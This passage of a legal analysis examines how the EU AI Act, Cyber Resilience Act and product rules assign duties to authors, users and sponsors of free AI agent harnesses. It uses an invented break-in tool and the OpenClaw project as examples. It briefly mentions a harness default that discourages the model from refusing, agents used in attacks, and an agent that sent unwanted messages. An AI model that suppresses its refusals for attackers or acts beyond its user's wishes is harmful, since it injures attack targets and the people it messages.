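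The Commission could not easily close this gap by itself. Article 7 allows it to add a use to Annex III if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. When it judges the risk, it must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether reports show that its use has already caused harm, and the attacks of 2026 would be relevant to both. The new use must also fall within one of the eight existing areas. The Commission might therefore be able to add tools for attacking critical infrastructure, but a general category of attack tools would probably require the EU's legislators to amend the Act again.

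### What a disclaimer can settle

Many attack tools include a line such as "for authorised testing only". The line doesn't affect Gatehand's risk class under the AI Act. Annex III includes neither authorised testing nor unauthorised break-ins, so Gatehand would stay outside the high-risk category even if its author deleted the line. The line may matter more in criminal law, where an author's intent can count.

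Under the AI Act, disclaimers matter most when a provider wants to keep a versatile system out of a listed use, such as when the terms of a general assistant exclude employment decisions. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that such an exclusion works only if the rest of the provider's material is consistent with it, so an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The Commission also considers that if the material presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given its capabilities.

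If an assistant's terms ruled out recruitment but its gallery of examples included an agent that sorts CVs, the disclaimer would fail. If every document instead limited the assistant to its user's own email and calendar, and no example contradicted this, the exclusion should hold even though a determined employer could still make the assistant rank applicants. An employer who did that could take on the provider's duties by changing the system's purpose.

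In the draft, the Commission explains that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but it also treats some foreseeable uses as part of that purpose. These positions are compatible only because the provider's documents largely determine which uses count as misuse. An employer's use of a general harness to rank applicants, for example, is misuse if the provider clearly excluded it, but part of the intended purpose if the provider left the matter open. Providers therefore have a strong incentive to write careful exclusions, which may deter some customers but do not make the harness safer.

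An open-source author cannot put the exclusion in the licence, because an open-source licence may not restrict fields of use. The author can still state it on the project's front page and in the instructions, since describing what a program is for does not take away anyone's right to use it differently. The Commission's list of relevant material includes contracts and terms of service, so an authority might object that the licence permits every use. That objection would be weak, because it would apply equally to all open-source software.

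### Brain Products and the American rule

In November 2012, the Court of Justice ruled on the purpose of a versatile device in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (case C-219/11). BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system that records human brain activity. Brain Products, a competitor, asked the German courts to stop the sales because BioSemi had not certified ActiveTwo as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend ActiveTwo for medical use, and that ActiveTwo was not a medical device merely because it could be turned into a diagnostic one.

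The 1993 directive's definition of a medical device included equipment that the maker intended for investigating "a physiological process", without expressly requiring a medical purpose. Read literally, this covered ActiveTwo. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice whether a medical purpose was also necessary, and the EU court held that it was. It noted that many sports products measure how organs function without any medical use, and that making their sellers certify them as medical devices would be unjustified.

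The judgment supports Gatehand's author on one point, which is that a product's ability to do something, even when obvious, does not make that its purpose. But the judgment is weak authority for relying on disclaimers. The German court had asked what the definition meant, so the Court of Justice did not have to investigate whether BioSemi's account of its own purpose was true. If BioSemi had told researchers that ActiveTwo was not for medical use while advertising it to hospitals for diagnosing epilepsy, its sales materials would have contradicted the disclaimer, and under the directive those materials are part of the evidence of intended purpose.

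The American rule for medical devices is broader. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling, and a parallel rule, 21 CFR 201.128, covers drugs. Regulators can infer this intent from the product's design or composition, the circumstances of its distribution, and what the company and its representatives say, including in advertising and conversation. In December 2024, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration sent warning letters to online sellers of weight-loss drugs with labels such as "research use only". It relied on the sellers' own websites as evidence that they intended the drugs for people.

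These rules do not apply to agent harnesses, but they show how an authority could examine a disclaimer more closely. Suppose Gatehand's front page mentions only authorised testing, but its author answers forum questions from people who plainly have no permission to attack their targets. Under the American approach, the author's answers, the decision to keep helping and the tool's design would all be evidence of intended purpose. A default instruction that discourages the model from refusing, such as Cairn's, might suggest that the author wanted unauthorised attacks to succeed, although a lawful tester could want the same default.

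The European definition does not list design as evidence. A harness's instructions to the model are also different from the "instructions for use" in Article 3(12), which tell the deployer what the system is for. An authority could still learn about the design from the technical documentation, and the author's forum answers would probably count as statements. The draft guidelines bring the European approach closer to the American one, because the Commission considers a system's capabilities when the provider has described its use broadly. European authorities still start from what the provider has communicated, whereas American ones can treat design and distribution as evidence of intent in their own right.

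Even the American rule has a limit that would help an honest author. Since 2021, a company does not intend an unapproved new use of an authorised device merely because it knows that health care providers use the device that way. This limit is specific to medicine, where doctors may lawfully use devices for unapproved purposes, but it separates knowing about a use from intending it. An author's knowledge that criminals have used a harness does not by itself change the harness's intended purpose. A legal duty to respond to the misuse would need some other basis.

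### Can a general agent have a fixed purpose?

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are harder to classify than a recruitment tool or Gatehand because their users can give them almost any task. Some researchers conclude that intended purpose is the wrong basis for regulating such agents. Their argument combines a claim about the law with claims about how agents work and how people use them.

The legal premise is that a provider fixes a system's purpose in advance and that this purpose determines its risk class. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe the law as less settled. They write that it is unclear whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class just by describing an agent's use as something outside Annex III, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use it. They welcome the draft guidelines as a clarification, but the draft's general principles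 deal with the provider's presentation and the system's capabilities, and do not make later use decisive. The premise is therefore roughly right if "purpose" means the impression given by all of the provider's material, not by a single sentence in it.

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) calls the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose, together with its concept of foreseeable misuse, a "foundational flaw". The paper infers that neither concept fits an agent, because an agent finds its own route to a goal and the developer cannot foresee any of the steps in between.

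This is the weakest part of the argument, because an agent's purpose can be predictable even when its steps are not. A recruitment agent that searches a database its developer has never heard of is still recruiting. The developer can also foresee a kind of misuse without predicting particular actions. For example, a developer could have foreseen that an agent with unrestricted access to a messaging app might send too many messages, even though nobody could have predicted which ones OpenClaw would send to Chris Boyd's wife.

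Another point in Osmond and Jego's paper counts against this claim. The UK's data protection regulator had warned that an agent's purposes might be too wide. Osmond and Jego reply that the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the tools an agent can use strictly limit its purpose. If that is right, whoever writes the instructions and chooses the tools can define a purpose.

The claim about users is stronger. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents are general in design and adaptable, so it is hard to determine in advance where people will use them. Someone could connect OpenClaw to a calendar and later to a folder of job applications without changing any code. A company that sells an agent to a few large customers can ask how they plan to use it, but the developer of a free harness usually can't.

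An unknown context causes problems beyond classification, because many of the Act's duties refer to the intended purpose. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose, and the provider of a high-risk system must test it against measures suited to that purpose before release. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the required measure of accuracy works for some agents, even when their task is known. An agent that allocates limited housing assistance might have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, with no single correct allocation. The provider of a general assistant would not even know which task to test.

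Gardhouse and colleagues conclude from these claims that systems with significant effects might escape the Act's main obligations. The Commission's draft guidelines reduce that risk but create the opposite one, because an agent advertised as able to do anything could be high-risk by default. It would then have duties designed for recruitment and credit scoring, even if every user only wanted help with email. Gatehand, which is advertised for one dangerous job, would have none of those duties.

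Nannini and colleagues instead classify agents by the domain in which they work, the external actions they take and the people whose rights they affect. They argue that these factors determine which rules apply, because most agents have much the same internal design. A customer-service agent that answers questions and issues refunds has limited duties under the AI Act, but it can become high-risk once a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. An accounting agent can also become high-risk if it moves from processing invoices to assessing people's creditworthiness. In their view, the provider's basic task is to list all the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons.

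This is a good answer for an agent that an organisation has already set up. An inspector can check whether a bank's agent has access to loan applications, and that access is harder to disguise than a purpose. The approach also fits the Act better than it may appear to, because the definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use. An inventory would supply better evidence of purpose, but it could not replace purpose altogether without an amendment, since Article 6 and Annex III still refer to what a system is intended for.

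The answer works less well for a harness that someone has only published. Its author can list the tools that come with it, but not the accounts and files that users will connect later. It is also hard to infer the eventual use from some tools. An agent with a web browser can open a newspaper or a database of job applicants, and one that can run commands can do nearly anything the user's computer allows. A complete inventory is possible only after someone, often the user, has configured the harness for a particular job.

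Classifying harnesses by their actions would at least cover Gatehand's attacks on computers, which the present list of high-risk uses does not. Lawmakers could create a category for attacking computers and require safeguards such as a record of every login attempt. But this classification would not separate the bank's security team from the thief, because the bank's permission is not one of the agent's actions.

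## Who is the provider and who is the deployer of a free harness

A stated purpose has legal effect only if it comes from a provider, and a high-risk system needs a provider to manage its risks. The provider is obvious when a company sells a finished product, but less so with a free harness, where the author writes the code, another company usually trains the model, and the user puts the two together. The EU AI Act assigns roles according to what each person does with an "AI system", so the first question is when a harness becomes an AI system.

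### Is a harness without a model an AI system?

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after release, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists the definition's seven elements from the European Commission's guidelines, including inference.

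Gatehand, the invented break-in harness, has most of the elements of an AI system by itself. It runs on a machine, works towards a goal without constant supervision, and sends commands that can change other computers. But its code only follows fixed rules for sending prompts and running commands, and the model works out which commands to propose. The argument against calling it an AI system is that it infers nothing until a user connects a model.

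Article 25 of the Act also supports this view. It lists tools and components separately from AI systems among the things a third party may supply for a high-risk system, so the Act allows for software that is only one part of a system. The European Commission also treats an interface as a component in its answer on agents, and reasons that an agent is an AI system because it usually has an interface. A harness could likewise be a component that turns a model into a system.

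The case for calling Gatehand an AI system starts from the words "designed to operate". Gatehand's author designed it to work with a model, and it has no other use. Its front page presents it as a tool that finds weaknesses, and it is still that tool without a model, just as a torch sold without batteries is still a torch. Exempting harnesses that come without a model would also create a risk of evasion. The company that sells a harness for ranking job applicants could remove the model, tell each customer to paste in an access key from a model supplier, and say that it no longer supplies an AI system, even though its customers would end up with the same product as before.

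The comparison with a torch is weak because the model largely determines what a harness can do, whereas any battery of the right size gives much the same light. The evasion argument is stronger, but it applies mainly to sellers who steer their customers towards a particular model. A sensible test would therefore be how much the publisher leaves for the user to decide. NVIDIA's NemoClaw leaves very little. According to OpenClaw, one command installs both the OpenClaw harness and NVIDIA's open models, so NemoClaw looks like a complete AI system. Gatehand accepts any model and comes with none, so it is closer to a component.

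The Commission has not settled the question. It describes only what an agent "typically" contains, because people use "agent" for different kinds of artefact. Until the answer is clearer, the author of a harness like Gatehand has to consider both possibilities.

### What makes someone a provider or a deployer

Under Article 3, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The definition applies whether or not the provider charges for the system. A developer who writes the code but neither supplies the system nor starts using it is therefore not a provider.

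Placing a system on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count direct downloads as supply. A consultancy that gives away a complete AI agent to attract clients therefore places it on the market. A volunteer who publishes the same agent as a hobby probably does not, although the answer is less clear if the project takes donations or sells support.

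Putting a system into service means either supplying it "for first use directly to the deployer" or starting to use it oneself in the EU, in both cases for its intended purpose. This definition does not mention commercial activity. Read literally, it might cover a volunteer whose agent a company downloads and uses for the first time. But then almost any download for professional use would count, and the commercial condition in the other definition would have little effect. "Directly to the deployer" more naturally describes delivery to a known user, as when a programmer builds an agent for one charity. That programmer could be a provider even if unpaid.

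Own use covers systems that an organisation builds for itself. The Commission's example is a public authority that develops a scoring system in-house to predict fraud by recipients of a household allowance. The authority puts the system into service by deploying it, even though nobody else receives a copy. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before release, so Gatehand's author does not become a provider by testing unfinished versions on a practice machine.

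A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. The Commission explains authority as responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used. If a bank's employee runs Gatehand under the bank's procedures, the bank, not the employee, is the deployer.

The bank also remains the deployer if contractors run Gatehand on its behalf and under its control. If the bank instead hires a testing firm that brings Gatehand and decides how to use it, the firm is probably the deployer. The bank's permission makes the attack lawful but does not give the bank authority over the firm's tools.

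### The user who puts the system together

Suppose the testing firm downloads Gatehand, connects it to an open-weight model on its own servers and uses them on clients' networks. If a bare harness is not an AI system, the firm created one by connecting the harness to the model. It also put that system into service for its own use, which would make it both provider and deployer. The Commission accepts that an organisation has both roles if it develops a system and then uses it.

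Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, a general-purpose AI model and an AI system, each with its own provider. The system's provider may also be its deployer.

The weak point in this reasoning is whether a firm "develops" a system by connecting a model, which may only involve pasting an access key into a settings file. If that is not development, the system has no provider, because the author supplied only a component and the firm developed nothing. If it is development, a huge number of ordinary users may be providers. OpenClaw claims that people create 4.5 million new agents with its software every week, and every business that sets one up in the EU could be a provider.

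Both results are unattractive, and it is probably better to ask how much the user decided. A firm that selects the model, writes new standing instructions and adds its own tools has plausibly developed a system. If a firm accepts every default, it has contributed little, and it makes more sense to treat the publisher's package as the AI system.

The provider's role matters much more for a high-risk use. Suppose a small employer connects a model to a free general harness and configures it to rank job applicants. If the employer is the provider, it must manage the system's risks, test it and document it, even though it wrote neither the harness nor the model. It may also lack a clear statement of intended purpose, because a provider normally states the purpose in material it gives to others, and this employer has no customers for the system. An authority would probably have to infer the purpose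 from the employer's internal documents and the agent's standing instructions.

Gardhouse and colleagues offer some support for giving the employer duties. They argue that a model's supplier cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone uses the model with particular tools in a particular setting, so risk management has to continue during use. But they also point out that model suppliers generally have more expertise and resources than the organisations that use their models. The employer knows why it wants to rank applicants, but may know very little about where the model fails. It cannot require the harness's author to help, because the Act's rule on written agreements between providers and their suppliers exempts free and open-source tools.

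### How Article 25 moves the provider's role

A high-risk system may change hands or be put to a new use after release. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which consolidates the rule with the 2026 amendments, sets out three circumstances in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the system's provider.

Rebranding a harness is one way to become its provider. If a staffing agency puts its own name on a company's harness for ranking applicants, the agency becomes the provider, although a contract between the two can allocate the duties differently.

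The agency also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification and the harness remains high-risk. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If the agency replaces the harness's model with a cheaper one that ranks applicants less accurately, and the company's assessment covered only the original model, the replacement is probably a substantial modification. It is not one if the assessment covered both models.

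The third circumstance is a new purpose that makes the system high-risk. For example, an employer who adapts an email and calendar assistant to rank job applicants takes over the provider's duties.

In each case, the original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but remains the provider of unchanged copies. It must also help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and giving access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out these forms of help. The original provider does not have to give them if it has clearly specified that others must not change its system into a high-risk one. Saying so in the assistant's documentation could therefore save its provider considerable work, though it would leave the employer with less information about how the assistant fails.

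Article 25(1) does not apply if the system is outside the high-risk category both before and after the change. Suppose someone publishes a fork of Gatehand that removes the approval step before each login attempt. The fork is more dangerous, but break-ins are not a high-risk use, so the change does not trigger Article 25(1). The fork's maintainer can be a provider only under the ordinary definition in Article 3.

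If a company instead adds a feature that tests employees with deceptive emails and ranks them for their managers, the new version may be high-risk. If Gatehand was already an AI system on the market, Article 25(1) would make the company the provider. If Gatehand was only a component, the company would still be the provider, because it had developed a new AI system and put it into service. The company would therefore be responsible for the ranking in both cases, though Gatehand's status can affect whether the original author owes any help.

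Some agents change while they run, for example by saving notes that influence their later decisions. Nannini and colleagues identify the boundary between anticipated adaptation and substantial modification as a particular problem for agents. A provider can plan for an agent to remember a recruiter's preferred format. It is less clear how to classify the change if the agent gradually learns to reject applicants whom the recruiter tends to ignore. The agent may no longer behave as it did when it was assessed, but Article 25(1) refers to modifications that a third party makes, and the recruiter may not know that anything has changed. It seems more reasonable to hold the original provider responsible, because it chose to let the agent learn from its users.

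In mid-2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which helps to implement the Act, was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Commission promises to explain in more detail when each of the three circumstances applies.

### Seven people and Gatehand

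The table shows how these rules apply to seven people or companies connected with Gatehand, assuming that they are all in the EU, that the author publishes the code without a model, and that nobody has given Gatehand a high-risk use.

| Person or company | Role if the bare harness is not an AI system | Role if the bare harness is an AI system | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer author | None | Probably none, but provider if publication is part of a commercial activity | A hobby project is not a supply in the course of a commercial activity |
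| Company sponsoring the project | None | None | It pays for the work but does not supply Gatehand under its own name |
| Maintainer of a fork | None | Provider of the fork if publication is part of a commercial activity | The maintainer develops a changed version and publishes it under a new name |
| Seller of a paid edition with a model connected | Provider | Provider | The seller supplies a complete system commercially |
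| Model supplier | Provider of the model | Provider of the model | The Act treats the model and the AI system separately |
| Firm whose employee runs Gatehand at work | Deployer, and also provider if the firm developed the system by connecting a model | Deployer | The firm has authority over the employee's use |
| Private person at home | Possibly provider, but not deployer | None | The exception for personal use is part of the definition of a deployer only |

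Funding a harness does not by itself make a sponsor its provider. In September, Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* that Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, sponsors the foundation behind OpenClaw. Red Hat also has a team working on OpenClaw, including one of the project's core maintainers. None of this makes Red Hat the provider, because OpenClaw does not appear under Red Hat's name. But the definition of a provider includes anyone who "has an AI system developed". If Gatehand's sponsor commissioned a version that included a model and released it commercially under its own brand, the sponsor would be the provider even if the volunteer had written every line.

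The maintainer's role would be different if the code were unchanged. A company that offers an exact copy of someone else's AI agent for download as part of its business, under the original name, is probably a distributor. This is the Act's term for someone other than the provider or importer who makes a system available on the EU market. If the company puts its own name on the copy, Article 25(1) makes it the provider only when the agent is high-risk.

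A model provider can also be the provider of an AI system. OpenAI is both, because it supplies models and publishes the coding agent Codex. If a user runs Gatehand with an OpenAI model, OpenAI is still the provider of the model, but it has not supplied Gatehand.

The entry for the private person covers someone like the student who connects a model to Gatehand and attacks a practice machine at home. The student is not a deployer, because the use is personal and non-professional. But the definition of a provider has no such exception, and it includes people who develop a system and put it into service for their own use. Read literally, it could make the student a provider. Lawmakers probably did not intend to relieve hobbyists of a deployer's duties while giving them a provider's heavier ones. A court could avoid this result by deciding that connecting a model to existing code is not development,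 but that decision would also help businesses that only make such connections.

### Is crime for profit a professional activity?

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the exception for personal use does not cover thieves, even though they are often private individuals. The guidelines treat any activity from which a person regularly gains an economic benefit as professional, and state that criminal activities "should not be considered purely personal".

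The first reason clearly covers the hacker behind the busiest Cairn campaign, if the motive was money. The second also covers someone who breaks into a former partner's email once, out of spite. That result is harder to reconcile with the Act, because the definition of a deployer refers only to "a personal non-professional activity", not to whether the activity is lawful, and such a break-in is criminal but hardly professional. The Commission emphasises that the activity must be both personal and non-professional, and its argument must be that an attack on somebody else is not personal in the relevant sense. That reading is possible, but a court could disagree.

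A thief who runs Gatehand for profit is therefore a deployer, just like the bank that runs it with permission. If connecting a model counts as development, both may also be providers. Because Gatehand is not high-risk, both have few duties under the Act. The thief's status as a deployer would matter more if the attack involved a practice that the Act prohibits, such as harmful manipulation. The Commission interprets "use" in the prohibitions to include any misuse, even if the provider's terms excluded it.

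Spies may be exempt for a different reason. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Commission explains that this depends on the purpose of the activity, not on who carries it out. The exemption could cover an EU government's intelligence service using Gatehand, or a contractor working for it. It is doubtful that it also covers a foreign government's agents who break into a European company, because the Commission takes its description of national security from judgments about the interests of EU member states, and such an attack would not serve those interests.

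### OpenClaw's move to a foundation

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in Austria. In February 2026, he announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer OpenClaw to a foundation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" (quoted in Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

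That foundation now exists. OpenClaw's announcement describes it as an American non-profit with full-time staff, including engineers who maintain the code. OpenAI is a major donor, supports the running of models, and has a team called Claw Labs that works on shared improvements. Steinberger leads that team and "keeps making the calls" on OpenClaw, especially the technical ones. Control is therefore divided between the foundation, which looks after the project and pays its staff, and an OpenAI employee who makes many of the decisions.

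If OpenClaw is an AI system, the foundation is the most likely provider of the versions it releases. It employs people to develop the software and supplies it under a name it looks after. Steinberger's technical authority does not make him the provider, just as a car company's chief engineer is not the manufacturer of its cars. OpenAI pays for some of the work and contributes to it, but to meet the definition of a provider it would also have to supply OpenClaw under its own name or trademark.

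The foundation may not be a provider, for two reasons. OpenClaw may be only a component, since it lets users connect many different models. The foundation may also be supplying it outside any commercial activity, since it is a non-profit and gives the software away. Neither reason is conclusive. A non-profit can still engage in commercial activity, and the foundation's partners include large companies that build products on OpenClaw.

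If the copies that Steinberger published before the transfer were AI systems on the EU market, Steinberger was probably their provider. None of the circumstances in Article 25(1) is a simple change of ownership, and two of them apply only to systems that are already high-risk. The foundation therefore becomes a provider by releasing new versions, but it does not clearly inherit responsibility for the old ones. People may keep running old copies for years, so two providers could be responsible for different versions of the same project.

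The roles are clearer for companies that build their own products on OpenClaw's code. NVIDIA supplies NemoClaw with models included, and Microsoft has announced Microsoft Scout, a set of agents for businesses that also uses OpenClaw's technology. If NVIDIA and Microsoft supply these products in the EU, they are the providers, because each offers a working system under its own brand. The uncertainty over who is responsible for OpenClaw therefore mostly affects people who download the free version and set it up themselves.

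### When the author and the user are both outside the EU

The Act can apply to authors and users outside the EU. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service there, wherever they are established. The law firm Freshfields says the Act also applies to providers and deployers in other countries if people use the system's output in the EU.

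Suppose Gatehand's author lives in Brazil and publishes the code on GitHub, where anyone in the EU can download it. The Austrian regulator RTR says that authorities should not presume a product is available on the EU market just because its website is accessible there. They should consider factors such as where the seller delivers, which languages it offers and how customers can pay. These factors suit an online shop better than a free download, which reaches every country and needs no payment. Even so, a German translation or an offer of paid support to European companies would suggest that the author was supplying the EU market, while an English page with neither would be weak evidence of this.

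Suppose a thief in Canada uses Gatehand to break into a bank in Frankfurt. The author's publication may not have reached the EU market, so whether the Act applies would depend on where the output is used. The model's proposed commands are outputs, and they take effect on a server in Frankfurt. If that counts as use in the EU, the thief is a deployer under the Act. But the person using the output is in Canada and the bank is only the target, so nobody in the EU has used the system in the ordinary sense.

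The wider view protects people in the EU better, and it fits the definition of an AI system, which refers to outputs that can influence virtual environments. But the rule covers providers as well as deployers, so if Gatehand were an AI system and its author a provider, a single attack by a stranger could bring the author under EU law. Recital 22, in the Act's introduction, offers some protection because it refers to output intended for use in the EU, and the Brazilian author, unlike the thief, did not intend to attack Frankfurt.

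An attack usually has no connection to the EU when the harness's author, the attacker and the target are all outside it. Most attacks in the busiest Cairn campaign had targets outside the EU. For those attacks, the AI Act would not apply to an author and an attacker who were both outside the EU, unless the author had separately supplied Cairn to the EU market.

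## What European law asks of people who only publish code

A volunteer in the EU who publishes Gatehand for free has three European laws to consider. The AI Act regulates AI systems, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices, and the Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage that defective products cause. All three exempt most free code, but they define the exemption differently, and an author can lose it by earning money from the code.

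### The AI Act's open-source exemption

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the AI Act, unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, points out that the exemption therefore covers only systems with minimal or no risk, whose providers have no obligations anyway.

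The exemption therefore makes little difference to Gatehand's author. Even if Gatehand is an AI system, its author has no high-risk duties, because break-ins are not among the high-risk uses. The same would be true of a company that sold the program and kept its source code secret. But a company that gave away a complete agent for ranking job applicants would have all the high-risk duties, whatever the agent's licence.

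Transparency is the exception most likely to affect a free harness. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Someone who installs Gatehand already knows, but someone who receives a text message from a stranger's OpenClaw agent may not, so the provider of a messaging agent could have to build in a notice even if the agent is free. Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Most agents write text, but an author who supplies no model has little control over how the model writes it.

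Article 25(4) covers harnesses that become part of someone else's high-risk system. If a recruitment company builds its applicant-ranking agent on other firms' tools, it needs written agreements with those firms that give it the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. Authors who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement. The company can read a free harness's code, but it has to test for itself how the harness behaves with a particular model and real CVs.

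Recital 89, in the AI Act's introduction, encourages open-source developers to document their work, for example with model cards, which are short standard descriptions of what a model does and where it fails. A harness developer could write a similar page listing the harness's tools, default permissions and known faults, but does not have to.

Under Recital 103, the exceptions for open-source components are not meant for authors who charge for a component or make money from it in some other way, such as through paid technical support. Putting the code in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from it.

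### When free software counts as commercial

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), can apply to a harness without a model whether or not the harness is an AI system. It covers software and hardware if the maker means it to exchange data with a device or network, or if people can be expected to use it that way. Gatehand clearly fits, because it is software that has to connect to both a model and a target. But the CRA applies to manufacturers only if they supply a product "in the course of a commercial activity", so whether it applies to the maker of a free harness depends almost entirely on what that phrase means.

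The CRA's introduction lists signs of commercial activity besides charging for the software itself. They include charging more than cost for technical support, using the software as a platform to make money from other services, accepting donations that exceed the cost of the work, and requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

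The European Commission adopted non-binding guidance on these rules on 27 July 2026. On two points it is more generous than the introduction might suggest. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the option to buy support or training separately does not by itself make free software commercial, and neither does a donation link, even if donations exceed costs. Donations do make it commercial if they are really a price. The Commission's March draft of the guidance gave the example of a publisher who provides security updates only to donors.

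Another example in the draft closely resembles Gatehand. Someone publishes a free command-line tool that anyone can install, and separately offers users paid training. The Commission concluded that this person has not placed the tool on the market. The same person could still lose the AI Act's exceptions for open-source components because of what Recital 103 says about paid support. An author who runs paid Gatehand courses might therefore count as non-commercial under one law but not the other.

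The platform test matters more for harnesses than for most free software, because a harness needs a model and somebody usually charges for the model. The draft describes a free, open-source VPN (a program that routes internet traffic through another server) whose users can pay the publisher for extra servers. The Commission treated that program as commercial because the publisher uses it to make money from another service. By the same reasoning, OpenAI probably supplies Codex commercially, because the free harness brings customers to its paid models. Gatehand works with any model, and its author earns nothing from which one users choose, so this reasoning does not apply to it. It might apply if a model supplier paid the author a commission for each new customer.

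Who financed the work is irrelevant. Under the draft, an individual developer does not place software on the market when a manufacturer pays them to add a feature to a free project and they publish the result for everyone. A bank could likewise pay Gatehand's author to add a better report format without making the author a manufacturer.

Under the draft guidance, responsibility for software falls on whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Somebody who sends Gatehand's author a bug fix has no duties under the CRA. Neither does a contributor who can change the code directly, as long as someone else decides what to release.

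Many companies offer a free "community" edition alongside a paid one, with almost the same code. The draft guidance treats these as separate products, of which only the paid one is on the market. A company may still have lighter duties for its free edition, but an individual's free edition is outside the CRA. Under the draft, individuals also get lenient treatment if they sell access and support together at a price that covers only their actual costs, which can include reasonable living expenses.

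### What a manufacturer must do

A company that sells a paid edition of Gatehand is a manufacturer under the CRA. Before release, it must assess the security risks of the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use. The product must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the risk assessment shows a need, the product must also keep out unauthorised users, for instance with a login, and limit the ways it can be attacked. The company must list the main components, prepare technical documentation, declare that the product complies and add the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity.

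After the sale, the company must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will probably use the product for less time, and must normally provide security updates free of charge. It must also keep the documentation for at least ten years.

A manufacturer that learns an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, when the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its reporting platform, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. They also cover products that were already on the market. Manufacturers' other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

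The CRA has stricter assessment procedures for "important" products, such as firewalls, password managers and antivirus software. The list mainly covers products that defend computers or that many other systems depend on, and does not include tools for attacking computers. A paid Gatehand would therefore face the ordinary procedure, even though the firewalls it tests would face a stricter one.

A company that builds its own product on a free harness is a manufacturer too, and must make sure that the harness does not compromise the product's security. It must report any vulnerability it finds in the harness to the maintainer and share any fix it writes. It does not become responsible for the harness as a separate product.

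### What a steward must do

Some free software is important to businesses even though nobody sells it, so the CRA created the role of open-source software steward. A steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and ensures its viability. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* names the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. as very likely examples. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports a working group's view that most open-source projects have no steward because no company or foundation supports them.

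A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities, though the European Commission notes that they cannot fine a steward for breaking the rules. What a steward must report depends on what it does for the project. Under the draft guidance, a steward that only manages a project's brand and events has no reporting duty. One that runs the project's servers must report severe security incidents, and one that also supplies engineers must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

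The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward, because it pays engineers to maintain code that companies build into commercial products. The CRA does not treat a non-profit's open-source development as commercial if all its earnings after costs go to non-profit goals. If the foundation meets this condition, it would probably have to report exploited vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. It may not have to do so yet, because Article 24, which sets out stewards' duties, does not apply until December 2027.

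It is still unclear exactly who counts as a steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) that the Commission did not exempt organisations that give only incidental support. A security company that occasionally lends Gatehand's author a programmer is probably not a steward, since the definition requires systematic and sustained support, but an explicit exemption would have removed the doubt.

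In *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act*, Nilsen argues that the draft's flowchart leaves out cases like CPAN because it assumes that a central organisation publishes the software. CPAN is a volunteer-run archive of software for the Perl programming language, where the maintainers of each program publish their own work.

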